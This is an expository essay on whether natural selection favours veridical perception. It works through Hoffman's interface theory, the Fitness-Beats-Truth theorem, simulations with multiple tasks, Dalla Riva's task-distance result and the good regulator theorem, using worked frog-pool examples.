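Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested the idea with evolutionary games. Players from a large population meet in pairs and compete for three territories, each containing between 1 and 100 units of food. One player picks a territory, then the other picks from the remaining two. What a player gets from its territory determines how many offspring it has, and the offspring see the world as their parent does.

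The simplest game has two types of player. "Truth" players see the exact amount of food in each territory. "Simple" players see green if the amount is above some threshold and red if it isn't. Seeing more takes time and energy, so simple picks first, and each player loses energy for every bit of information it uses. Truth uses about 20 bits to look at three territories, and simple uses 3. For most thresholds, simple drives truth to extinction unless each bit takes very little energy. But simple's two colours are in the right order, since every green territory has more food than every red one. The game therefore only shows that a coarse view can beat a detailed one that takes more time and energy.

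Even here, where more food is always better, usefulness and accuracy differ slightly. When Mark and colleagues gave players more colours, the best boundaries bunched up at the high end of the scale, where the best territories are. Evenly spaced boundaries would have given better estimates of the amount of food.

The gap is wider when a player can have too much of something. In another game, the payoff is a bell curve that peaks at 50 units. Truth now competes with two players that each have three colours. The "critical realist" uses its colours for three successive ranges of quantity, so its encoding is order-preserving. The "interface" player assigns its colours by payoff, so a very small amount and a very large amount both look red. The critical realist doesn't have to prefer its highest colour, and in fact its rule is to choose the middle one whenever it can. These are the average payoffs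 against an interface opponent:

| Player | Information is free | Information costs truth 10% of its average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Interface | 61.77 | 61.38 |
| Critical realist | 59.05 | 58.66 |

The interface player beats the critical realist however much payoff information uses up, because both have the same number of colours and lose the same amount for them. The truth player loses to the interface player only if gathering information uses up more than about 4.3% of its payoff. That figure falls to 2.8% with thirty territories, and to 0.5% with three territories that each contain thirty resources, because the truth player then has much more to perceive. Whether exact perception goes extinct therefore depends on how much payoff it uses up, which the simulations vary as a setting and don't measure in any animal.

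Mark and colleagues are careful to say only that natural selection *can* drive truth to extinction, and they list many things their games leave out, including environments that change and animals that learn. In the later abstract for *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman makes the bolder claim that veridical perceptions are "never more fit" than payoff-tuned perceptions of equal complexity. The condition "of equal complexity" excludes the truth player, which sees a hundred levels. With that exclusion, the claim is close to true by definition, at least for a single fixed payoff, because no encoding with three colours can earn more than the three-colour encoding that earns the most.

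### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Simulations only cover the payoffs that somebody chose to simulate. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, try to prove something about all payoffs at once. They imagine an organism that must choose between territories using its percepts. It has a fixed perceptual map from states of the world to a finite set X of percepts. It also knows how probable each state is before it looks, and how much fitness each state would give it. There are two ways it might choose:

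- Truth works out which single state most probably caused each percept, looks up the fitness of that state, and picks the percept whose state has the highest fitness.
- Fitness-only works out the expected fitness of each percept *x*, which is F(*x*) = Σ *f*(*w*) P(*w* | *x*), where *f*(*w*) is the fitness of state *w* and P(*w* | *x*) is its probability given the percept. It picks the percept with the highest F.

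Their example has three foods and two percepts, and the percepts are noisy, so any food can cause either one.

| Food | Fitness | Prior probability | Probability given x₁ | Probability given x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 20 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| w₂ | 4 | 3/7 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| w₃ | 3 | 3/7 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Truth guesses that x₁ is w₂, which is worth 4, and that x₂ is w₃, which is worth 3, so it chooses x₁. The expected fitness of x₁ is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5. That of x₂ is higher, at 4 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 6.6, because x₂ has a one-in-five chance of being the food worth 20. Fitness-only chooses x₂, so Truth does worse even though its guesses about the food are the most probable ones.

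According to the theorem, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, across all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, is at least (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of percepts. A strategy that strictly dominates another eventually drives it to extinction in a very large population. The bound is 1/2 for five percepts and 0.98 for 101. It is negative for an organism with two percepts, like the one in the example, so it doesn't restrict the probability in that case.

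Fitness-only by definition picks the percept with the highest expected fitness, so Truth can't have a better first choice. If their first choices differ, Fitness-only does better in the game. To prove their bound, Prakash and colleagues therefore only need to estimate how often the first choices match. With *n* percepts, the first choices can match in *n* ways. The proof divides this by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories, which gives 2/(*n* − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the bound.

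This last step is weak because it treats the two first choices as unrelated, when the state that Truth considers is one of the states that Fitness-only averages over. If each percept has only one possible cause, the two strategies always agree. They also tend to agree if similar states have similar payoffs. The order-preserving frog, for instance, might take red to mean pool 1 or 2, green 3 or 4, and blue 5 or 6. Whichever pools it guesses, it will choose green, and so will a frog that averages. Prakash and colleagues get their result by allowing fitness to be "pretty much arbitrary," including functions that jump about everywhere.

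Using the theorem against accurate perception has a more basic problem. Truth and Fitness-only have the same perceptual map, so the theorem compares two ways of using the same encoding, not two encodings. It doesn't show whether the winner's percepts preserve any order in the world. Truth loses in the food example because it treats its best guess as certain, which is a mistake about how to make decisions. A nutritionist who knew all the probabilities in the table would choose x₂ without giving up on the truth about food.

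Prakash and colleagues could reply that Fitness-only organisms don't need to know any probabilities, because selection can simply give them a liking for x₂. That's right, but selection could also produce an organism that represents all three foods, tracks their probabilities and chooses x₂ for that reason, and the theorem can't be used to distinguish between the two kinds of organism.

### How often payoffs follow the order of the world

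Hoffman makes another argument, which does concern encodings, in a reply to critics published in the philosophy blog Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*. If payoffs happened to rise steadily with salinity, an encoding tuned to payoffs would also preserve the order of salinity. Hoffman asks how often payoffs will preserve the structure of the world in this way. He calculates the fraction of all possible payoff functions that do, and finds that it goes to zero as the numbers of states and payoffs go to infinity.

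In the frog example, with six pools and six possible payoffs, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 ways to assign payoffs to pools. Only 918 of these, or about 2%, have payoffs that either never fall or never rise as the water gets saltier. With ten pools and ten payoffs, the fraction is about 2 in 100,000.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to evolution only if all payoff functions are equally likely. Martínez mentions in a footnote to *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that the philosopher Cailin O'Connor thinks Hoffman isn't entitled to assume that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world. Most of the 46,656 functions are strange. In one, eggs thrive at salinities 1, 3 and 5 and die at 2, 4 and 6. Real eggs don't respond this way, because a slight increase in salinity usually makes only a slight difference to them.

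If payoffs are smooth, a payoff-tuned encoding will keep some of the order even when payoffs rise and then fall. The payoff-tuned frog gets the order right on each side of the peak but mixes up the two sides. Hoffman could object that "slightly saltier" is our description of the world, drawn from the senses whose accuracy is in question. That's fair, but his argument depends on a probability distribution over payoff functions as much as his critics' does. If we can't rely on our description of the world, we have no more reason to think all payoff functions are equally likely than to think smooth ones are more likely.

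### Whether the winner is wrong about anything

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen thinks the games don't show what Hoffman claims. In Leiter Reports' *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, he complains that Hoffman attacks an absurdly strong view of representation, on which a percept can represent something only by being identical to it. Hoffman replies that he requires only a structure-preserving map. Cohen answers that even this is too much if the map has to preserve *all* the structure. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour, and two objects can differ in size by too little for us to notice, but hardly anyone concludes from this that we don't see colour or size.

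Hoffman has the stronger argument about the 2010 games. The critical realist strategy in those games only has to keep three colours in order, and it still loses. But Cohen's point is a reason not to infer from these games that percepts represent nothing, because an encoding can fail to preserve one kind of structure and still match the world in another way.

His other complaint is more damaging. The interface player wins because its percepts track payoffs accurately. Cohen therefore describes the game as a contest between two accurate perceivers, one of payoffs and the other of resources, in a game designed so that payoffs don't track resources. Hoffman replies that payoffs aren't objective features of the world, because they would cease to exist if the organism did. Cohen says that this doesn't follow, since the fact that he has a hand also depends on an organism, and he can still see his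 hand accurately.

They also disagree about whether we have to know what a percept is about before we can call it true or false. Hoffman says we don't, just as an engineer can correct errors in a message without knowing what the message means. Cohen answers with the lantern signal "one if by land, two if by sea." How much information the lanterns carry depends on whether we count all sea routes as one possibility or as several. Similarly, if a territory with four cans of food is worth the same as one with five, the rules of the game don't settle whether an animal that can't tell them apart has missed something, so someone has to decide.

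Males of an Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with a certain kind of brown beer bottle. Hoffman takes this as evidence that their perception relies on tricks rather than truth. Martínez reports Cohen's suggestion that the beetle may be correctly perceiving a shiny brown surface. In that case, its perception is accurate, and its mistake is trying to mate with the bottle.

Cohen is right about the word "veridical." The payoff-tuned frog is right about how many tadpoles each pool will produce, a number that depends on real facts about water and eggs. But we still can't infer from the frog's success that its representation matches salinity.

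### Too little or too much

So far the frog has only had to accept or reject pools, but an animal that can improve its situation needs to know more. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, credit the psychologist Barton Anderson with the objection that an animal regulating its internal state needs to know whether it has too much of something or too little. For example, an animal that needs salt and one that has had too much are both badly off, but the first should seek salt and the second should avoid it.

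Suppose the frog can swim towards the sea, where the pools get saltier, or away from it. The order-preserving frog knows to swim towards the sea when it sees red and away when it sees blue. When the payoff-tuned frog sees red, it knows that the pool is bad but not which way to go.

A defender of the interface theory could reply that we have changed the payoffs. If swimming the wrong way leaves the frog with fewer tadpoles, selection will tune its percepts to that loss as well. This is a good reply, but for this task the payoff-tuned encoding is the order-preserving one. The frog should swim towards the sea from pools 1 and 2, stay put in 3 and 4, and swim away from the sea in 5 and 6. If it has three percepts and groups the pools by what it should do, it will group them as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}.

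### When payoffs change

Angelucci and colleagues object that environments change. They imagine sparrows that prefer to eat bigger worms. A mutation that makes worms smaller therefore spreads, and a sparrow now needs more worms to get the same amount of food. A sparrow with an interface strategy ignores the worms' size and keeps looking for the old number. Selection may take generations to retune the senses of such sparrows. A sparrow that can see how big the worms are will move to a place with more or larger worms.

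They also describe a model with two resources whose amounts rise and fall slightly out of step, where the payoff depends partly on the difference in timing. The interface strategy does better at first, but the strategy that roughly tracks both resources overtakes it. They call this model a sketch that needs further development.

Prakash and colleagues had already considered changing payoffs, and they say their theorem still applies. At any given moment, both strategies face the same fitness function, so Fitness-only still has the advantage. But the theorem assumes that the organism knows the fitness function, so it doesn't cover the sparrow, whose senses suit an outdated one.

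A change in the environment favours accurate perception only if it separates states that used to be worth the same. Suppose a parasite spreads through the fresher pools, so that the payoffs become 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, and both frogs relearn what their colours are worth. The order-preserving frog's error is about 0.083, and the payoff-tuned frog's is about 1.583. The best pools, 5 and 6, look blue and red to the payoff-tuned frog, but so do pools 2 and 1, where all the eggs die. Learning can't fix this, because the encoding has already lost the distinction. But if the parasite attacks the middle pools instead, and the payoffs become 3, 1, 0, 0, 1, 3, the payoff-tuned frog can relearn what its colours are worth and have an error of 0 again, while the order-preserving frog's error is about 0.667.

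### When one cue isn't enough

Martínez accepts Hoffman's bell-shaped payoffs for the sake of argument but objects to his assumption that a single cue determines the percept and the percept determines the action, regardless of what else the animal knows.

Martínez first rebuilds the model to show what this assumption does. An animal smells or sees a cue with a value between 0 and 1, gives it one of four colours, and chooses the option with the highest-ranked colour. With a bell-shaped payoff, the best order-preserving encoding earns 0.479 on average and the best payoff-tuned one earns 0.675. This gap is much wider than the one in the 2010 games, at least partly because the animal has to prefer its highest-ranked colour, which with an order-preserving encoding means choosing black bananas over yellow ones.

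Martínez then adds a second cue. Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his version, the best smell is around 0.2 if the bark is dark and around 0.8 if it is light, and the two kinds of bark are equally common. Neither smell nor bark colour alone is therefore much of a guide to how good a tree is. The part of the beetle that encodes smell doesn't receive the colour of the bark, but the part that makes the decision does.

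An encoding tuned to the payoffs for both kinds of bark at once yields about 0.44. An order-preserving encoding yields 0.66, provided the beetle prefers the highest-ranked colour when the bark is light and the lowest when it is dark. Martínez finds that the order-preserving encoding does better once the two best smells are more than about 0.15 apart. He concludes that when an animal has to combine information from different sources, it works best for each source to represent what is there and for the decision to come later.

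The comparison isn't quite even, because only the order-preserving encoding gets a decision rule that changes with the bark. A different encoding could use one colour for the best smells on dark bark and another for the next-best smells on either side of them, and do the same for light bark. It wouldn't preserve order, but it might do about as well with a decision rule that also changed with the bark. The model does show that the percept has to carry information about the smell that is useful for either kind of bark, rather than just a verdict on the tree.

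### From frogs to space and objects

Hoffman and his co-authors want to draw a much broader conclusion than that some animals confuse high and low values. Prakash and colleagues say that we tend to think the world is three-dimensional and full of objects because we perceive it that way. If selection doesn't push perception towards truth, they write, such beliefs have "no logical basis whatsoever."

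The theorem doesn't support this. It gives the Truth strategy the correct list of world states to choose from, and Truth loses because it uses only the most probable one. Its defeat therefore can't show that the list is wrong. Even if selection never favours accuracy as such, it might still produce accurate perception, as in the case of the frog that can swim.

The argument from counting payoff functions has a stronger conclusion, that percepts almost certainly fail to match the structure of the world. But it assumes that evolution tunes percepts to a payoff function drawn at random, with every possible function equally likely. Nobody, including Hoffman, has shown that the payoffs for seeing tables and cliffs are drawn this way.

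Hoffman's conclusion also undermines the premises he argues from. Jeremy Stafford-Deitsch, commenting on Leiter Reports, asks how Hoffman can argue from organisms and evolution to the claim that what we take to be real objects are only icons. Another commenter replies that Hoffman uses only the mathematics of evolutionary games, which describes abstract strategies without reference to space or genes. This avoids the contradiction. But we believe that strategies compete and reproduce because we have observed organisms doing so. If organisms are only icons, Hoffman needs another reason to think that the mathematics applies to whatever is behind them.

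Pendaran Roberts adds that if selection favours useful percepts over true ones, it should also favour useful reasoning over valid reasoning, in which case we couldn't trust the proof of the theorem. Hoffman and his co-authors suggest that selection may favour accurate mathematics. Roberts sees no reason to make an exception for mathematics, and says that testing the claim would itself rely on mathematics.

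### False beliefs that pay

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga makes a similar argument about beliefs in general. Selection acts on what animals do, and many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same behaviour. A man will run from a tiger if he thinks it will eat him, but also if he wants to pet it and thinks running away is the best way to do so. Plantinga concludes that if evolution and naturalism (the view that there is no God or anything like God) are both true, the probability that our beliefs are mostly true is low, or at least unknown. He argues that anyone who accepts both claims therefore has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including those two. He is arguing against naturalism, not evolution. One reply is that the man's odd belief works only with his odd desire, and would get him killed as soon as he wanted to get away from something. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett ask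 more narrowly whether selection has favoured any false beliefs because they were false and useful, and not just as side effects of systems that mostly work. They reject most of the candidates, and the best ones they find are positive illusions, such as thinking somewhat too well of ourselves and our prospects.

Mistakes in perception may also be useful. In a well-known example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, an animal sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives more often because it flees sooner. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, Christopher Stephens answers that this error helps if it affects only the animal's perception of predators. If it affects the animal's perception of distance in general, he argues, food will also look closer than it is, and the animal will waste effort on meals that are too far away.

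## Counting how many different tasks the model served

The animal in Stephens's answer has to use one sense of distance for both predators and food. The frogs haven't had to do this yet, because each has used its colours for one purpose at a time.

### A frog that also has to eat

Berke and colleagues give the frog a second purpose, eating fly larvae. The most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. Suppose the larvae in pools 1 to 6 are worth 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and each frog again learns the average payoff for each colour.

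| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual payoff from larvae | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Order-preserving frog's estimate | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff-tuned frog's estimate | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each of the payoff-tuned frog's colours covers one fresher pool and one saltier pool whose payoffs add up to 5. It therefore expects the same meal everywhere, and its colours don't help it find food at all. If both frogs look for laying sites and food equally often, these are their mean squared errors:

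| | Eggs | Larvae | Average of both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving frog | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| Payoff-tuned frog | 0 | 2.917 | 1.458 |

Even an uncommon second task can change the ranking. The order-preserving frog has the lower average error if more than one decision in 17 is about food.

But this second task favors the order-preserving frog, because the payoff from larvae is just 6 minus the salinity. Suppose instead that the frog also needs somewhere to hide, and a predator patrols the middle pools, so that hiding in pools 1 to 6 is worth 3, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 3. The payoff-tuned frog now has no error on either task, while the order-preserving frog has an average error of 0.417. The payoff-tuned frog would still make no errors if we added a hundred more tasks with the same symmetry. Adding tasks doesn't require an encoding to distinguish more pools if the same pools are interchangeable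 in every task.

### Eleven levels and two colours

In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether an animal with many goals would evolve more accurate perception. They saw "no principled reason why" it should, and left the question open until somebody had modelled it. Berke and colleagues modelled it by simulating evolution.

Berke and colleagues simulated agents that see each of eleven resource levels as red or green. Each run starts with 1,000 agents that assign the colours at random. In every generation, each agent makes 100 choices. For each choice, it gets a selection of levels and a payoff function from the run's set of tasks. It works out whether red or green items are worth more on average for that task, then picks an item of that colour. Agents have offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of an offspring's eleven colours has a 0.001 chance of flipping. Berke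 and colleagues left out payoff functions that only rise or only fall, because an encoding tuned to one automatically preserves order. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks.

| Number of tasks | Runs in which an order-preserving encoding was the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% are mostly cases in which the best levels happened to lie near one end of the scale. Luck can't explain the 97%, because only about 1% of the possible encodings preserve order and the starting populations were random. By the end of the runs with 2,000 tasks, 82% of all agents divided the scale near the middle, with five levels in one colour and six in the other. There are 462 ways to divide eleven levels into groups of five and six, and all carry the same amount of information about the level. Only two keep the levels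 in order, so selection was favouring something besides information.

A second set of simulations used just two tasks and varied how much their payoff curves overlapped. When the curves were almost identical, 90% of runs ended with an encoding that didn't preserve order. When they overlapped by about half, order-preserving encodings won 91% of runs, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, they won all of them. (These runs used broader payoff curves than the first set, so the 91% isn't directly comparable with the 12% for five tasks.)

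Berke and colleagues conclude that people probably perceive the world as it is, but their winning agents can only tell low levels from high ones. Every agent also starts out knowing the payoff function for whatever task it faces. It couldn't have learned all those payoffs for itself, because it makes only 100 choices in its life and so meets at most 100 of the 2,000 tasks. The simulations therefore test which senses would be best for a creature that already knows what everything is worth. A creature without that knowledge might gain less from the same senses.

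### If perception could change with the goal

A hungry frog might see the pools differently from a frog that is ready to lay. A frog that used the payoff-tuned encoding for eggs and the order-preserving one for larvae would have an average error of 0.125, compared with 0.208 for a frog that used the order-preserving encoding for both. The argument from many tasks therefore works only if perception stays the same when the goal changes. The frog's response to a colour must still change, because the order-preserving frog should look for green when it wants to lay and red when it wants to eat.

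Psychologists call perception "cognitively impenetrable" if goals and beliefs can't alter it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments seemed to show the opposite, for instance that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But that effect vanished when experimenters gave participants a different explanation for the backpack, which suggests the participants had been guessing what the experimenters wanted. Berke and colleagues say the issue is still very controversial, and they argue only for what follows if perception is impenetrable.

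Even if perception can change, it may change too slowly, as with the sparrows whose worms shrank. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* describes a hypothetical animal whose senses suited its needs perfectly on Wednesday. On Thursday the right amount of a resource is 75 units, but the animal can't tell 75 from 25, which is far too little.

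An animal could also have a separate sense for each task, which Berke and colleagues accept is possible if it has more perceptual dimensions than tasks. Suppose a frog has the payoff-tuned colours for eggs and three smells for larvae, and the smells group the pools as {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. A red pool with the first smell must be pool 1, and a red pool with the third must be pool 6. Together, the two senses distinguish every pair of pools except 3 and 4. More generally, if each sense distinguishes all the states that matter to its own task, the senses together distinguish all the states that matter to any of the tasks.

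Tuning perception to the average of all the payoffs does not save the single-task picture. The averages of the egg and larva payoffs in the six pools are 2.5, 2.5, 3, 2.5, 1 and 0. A frog tuned to them would see pools 1, 2 and 4 as the same colour, although pool 1 is the best place to eat and useless for eggs, while pool 4 is one of the two best places to lay. Even with four colours, one for each distinct average, the frog's error over the two tasks would be 0.778, more than three times that of the order-preserving frog with three colours. As Berke and colleagues say, an animal's fitness depends on what a thing is worth when the animal acts, and an average over all the animal's purposes can hide that.

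### Where the order came from

The numbers 1 to 11 affect these simulations only through the payoffs. Every payoff function is a smooth curve over the scale, so neighbouring levels are worth similar amounts for every task. If we shuffled the levels and drew the smooth curves over the new order, evolution would favour percepts that group neighbours in that order, because nothing else in the simulation refers to the original one. The original test would count those percepts as non-veridical.

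The experimenters chose the arrangement that all the tasks share, so the result is partly built in. The simulations do show that selection can find this arrangement, which is interesting because no single task favours it and the agents' colours start out random. But they can't show whether the payoffs real animals face are smooth over real physical quantities.

Berke and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They expect that if payoffs jumped about from one level to the next, no type of encoding would do better than any other. They defend the assumption as true almost by definition, since there would be no reason to perceive a dimension unrelated to payoffs.

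That defence is reasonable for salt, which acts gradually on both eggs and larvae, as a biologist could check. It's weaker for a large number of tasks, because those tasks all need to depend smoothly on the *same* dimension. Berke and colleagues give the example of a tree branch, which a person might want as kindling, a fishing pole, a splint or a flagpole. Dryness matters most for the kindling and length for the flagpole, so a branch can have dozens of uses while only a few of them depend on how accurately we see its length. They expect their result to carry over to things with several dimensions so long as the tasks far outnumber the dimensions, but they didn't simulate this.

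### Which distinctions the tasks require

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, replaces the counting of tasks with a measure of what they distinguish. The task distance between two states *w* and *v* is the mean squared difference in their payoffs:

σ²(*w*, *v*) = average over tasks of (*f*(*w*) − *f*(*v*))²

where *f*(*w*) is what state *w* is worth for a given task. More frequent or more important tasks can get more weight in the average. With eggs and larvae weighted equally, pools 1 and 6 differ by 0 in eggs and by 5 in larvae, so their distance is (0 + 25)/2 = 12.5. Pools 1 and 2 differ by 1 in both, so their distance is 1.

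Two states are task-equivalent if their distance is 0, meaning that no task in the set distinguishes them. For a frog that only lays eggs, pools 1 and 6 are task-equivalent, as are 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. If the frog also eats larvae, no two pools are task-equivalent. Adding a task can separate equivalent states, but it can never make separated states equivalent.

Dalla Riva proved that a fixed encoding allows perfect estimates of payoff on every task if and only if all the states that share a percept are task-equivalent. Zero error therefore requires at least as many percepts as there are groups of task-equivalent states. Three percepts are enough for eggs alone, but eggs and larvae together require six.

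The proof is short. The best estimate is still the average payoff of the states that share a percept, so the mean squared error is the variance around that average. We can also write a variance as a sum of squared differences between pairs. Averaging over the tasks turns these squared differences into task distances, so the total error is

R = ½ Σₓ (1/π(*x*)) Σ π(*w*) π(*v*) σ²(*w*, *v*)

where π(*w*) is the probability of state *w*, π(*x*) is the probability of percept *x*, and the inner sum covers every ordered pair of states that share *x*. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so R is zero only if every pair of states that share a percept has a distance of zero.

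Our frogs face six equally likely pools, grouped into three pairs, and each merged pair adds a twelfth of its distance to the error. The payoff-tuned frog merges pairs with distances of 12.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so its error is 17.5/12, or about 1.458. The order-preserving frog merges pairs with distances of 1, 0.5 and 1, so its error is 2.5/12, or about 0.208. Both results match the errors in the earlier table.

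The theorem is about estimating payoffs, but some tasks require less. A frog that only has to accept or reject a pool can treat two acceptable pools alike even if one is better, so it can succeed at every such decision without making every distinction the theorem requires.

### Too few percepts

Any frog with only three colours for eggs and larvae must make some errors. Dalla Riva shows that it does best by choosing the grouping with the smallest R, which tends to merge the states whose differences matter least. Of the 122 ways to sort six pools into at most three groups, the order-preserving frog's grouping is best for eggs and larvae, and the payoff-tuned frog's is best for eggs and hiding places. Berke and colleagues' agents also have too few percepts, with two colours for eleven levels, so Dalla Riva treats their winning encodings as the best available compromise.

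In his own simulations, Dalla Riva gave agents eleven percepts for eleven states, so zero error was possible. He compared six families of tasks. In the family that separated all the states about equally well, roughly 63% of agents evolved a different percept for every state. In the next family, about 17% did, and in the other four hardly any did. The number of tasks per generation made almost no difference. When two states had nearly the same value for every task in a family, selection only weakly favored telling them apart, and mutations merged them faster than selection could remove the merged versions.

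Average error did not reveal this. It was low in all six families, and highest in the one whose agents made the most distinctions. The agents in the other families merged states whose differences had little effect on their success, so a researcher who saw only their scores would have had no reason to suspect that any distinctions were missing.

Dalla Riva also proves that selection pushes an evolving population towards the best encoding that mutations can reach from where it starts, which may not be the best encoding overall. The theorem about zero error doesn't depend on evolution, so it also applies to an encoding that a machine has learned by training.

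The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026. It hasn't been peer reviewed, and its preprint page has no comments. The proof about zero error is easy to check by hand, but the convergence results rest on much longer mathematics, and it would be wise to wait for others to check them.

### Kept apart in no particular order

Dalla Riva calls an encoding fully veridical if every state has its own percept, whereas Berke and colleagues call an encoding veridical if its percepts are in order. An encoding can meet either definition without meeting the other. Dividing an eleven-level scale once in the middle preserves order but leaves only two percepts. A frog that sees each of six pools as a different colour has a percept for every state and can have zero error on any set of tasks. But there are 720 ways to assign six colours to six pools, and the order of the colours in the spectrum matches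 the order of salinity, forwards or backwards, in only two of them. The error depends only on which pools share a colour, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one of those two.

Even if the frog's six colours are scrambled, the order may still exist in what it expects from each colour. The frog still has to learn what each colour is worth when it's hungry, and those values run from 5 in the freshest pool to 0 in the saltiest. Ranking the colours by value therefore puts the pools in order of salinity. Someone who examined only the percepts would miss this.

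A smaller example shows that tasks can require telling states apart without requiring them to be ordered. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, another preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) go through every way of grouping four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The tasks are to report the first digit, report the second digit, or say whether the two digits differ. Two groups are enough for any one of these tasks, but any two of the tasks together require all four states to be separate. None of the tasks requires the states to be in any order.

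Their example also shows that a more detailed encoding can be less useful. An encoding with two groups, {00, 01} and {10, 11}, carries 1 bit of information and always identifies the first digit. One with three groups, {00, 10}, {01} and {11}, carries 1.5 bits, but the best guess of the first digit is right only 75% of the time. Splitting existing groups, however, never lowers the best possible score unless the extra detail carries a penalty.

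Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also took an agent that distinguishes all four states and tested it on a new task with its old responses. The agent always did worse than it could have. So a system that succeeds at one task and fails at a second may already represent the distinctions the second task needs, and only have to learn how to use them.

### What the interface theory can keep

Dalla Riva thinks Hoffman and his critics are each right about part of the problem. Selection preserves the distinctions that an animal's tasks require, but states that are equivalent for those tasks can look alike or different to the animal. Berke and colleagues similarly allow that the interface theory may suit an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle.

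Hoffman wouldn't accept such a narrow scope. He, Singh and Prakash maintain that even space, time and objects are the wrong terms for describing reality. Dalla Riva's theorem doesn't contradict this. It takes a set of states and their payoffs as given and shows which states an encoding has to keep apart, but it doesn't address whether the states are really pools of salty water. An animal could make every distinction it needs with arbitrary symbols as percepts, as long as it used them consistently.

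That leaves Hoffman's claim possible but doesn't support it. The single-task games seemed to support it because their percepts confused very different quantities, such as far too little and far too much. When an animal has to use the same percepts for tasks where the difference between those quantities matters, selection works against the confusion. Hoffman can still say that "too little" and "too much" are only terms in our interface, but then he can't use the confusion between them as evidence that perception gets reality wrong.

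Dalla Riva, one of the critics, considers the objection that his theorem is circular because it finds in perception only the distinctions it put into the tasks. He replies that the theorem is conditional, and that observation must settle which states an animal's tasks separate. This is a good answer for frogs, because a biologist can list the pools and count the tadpoles and larvae in each. It works less well for human perception, because nobody can list the states without relying on that perception.

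## Asking what competent action requires a model to contain

An encoding sorts the states of the world at one moment, and Dalla Riva's theorem shows how fine that sorting has to be. An agent that acts over time also has to deal with what happens next. Several proofs show that doing this well requires a model of the surroundings. They define "doing well" and "model" differently, and those definitions largely determine how much each proof shows.

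### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that counteracts disturbances, such as a thermostat, an airport control tower or a brain. Designers had treated modelling the system being regulated as one option among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that it was necessary, and hoped to base a "theoretical neurology" on the result.

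In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds if Z is as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is 0 if the outcome is always the same. Suppose a flood drops a frog into one of the six pools at random, and the frog can swim to any other. The entropy is 0 if the frog always ends up in pool 4, for example by swimming three pools towards the sea from pool 1 or two pools back from pool 6.

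According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state, so R is a function of S. To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes makes one response to a state and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common, so it isn't one of the best. All the responses that a best regulator makes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. Conant and Ashby call the resulting function from states to responses a model of the system.

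That is a very weak sense of "model." If a current carries everything to pool 4, a frog that floats passively in every pool is a perfect regulator, and its one unvarying response counts as a model of the pools. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. A frog that sometimes swims along the left bank and sometimes along the right may reach pool 4 just as reliably, though its response isn't a function of where it started. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex." Entropy measures only predictability, so a frog that always swims to pool 1 regulates perfectly even if all its eggs die there.

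Conant and Ashby do give an example that looks more like a world model. A cow can warm itself after its blood has cooled, which corrects an error that has already happened. But a cow can also anticipate the chill. When ice-cold air blows past, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin have detected the cold air. The theorem applies to both ways of regulating, so it can't show that a good regulator anticipates anything. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects more generally that the theorem's definition of an internal model is so permissive that it includes systems that don't use internal models.

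### When a regulator has to remember

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that in the theorem's proof the regulator receives the state of the system as its input. A device that copied its input to its output would therefore count as a model.

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator only some data X about the state, and has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. If two sets of data support the same probabilities for the state of the system, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves like a regulator that works out those probabilities and then acts on them, but it need not work out any probabilities itself. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the argument to outcomes that are partly random.

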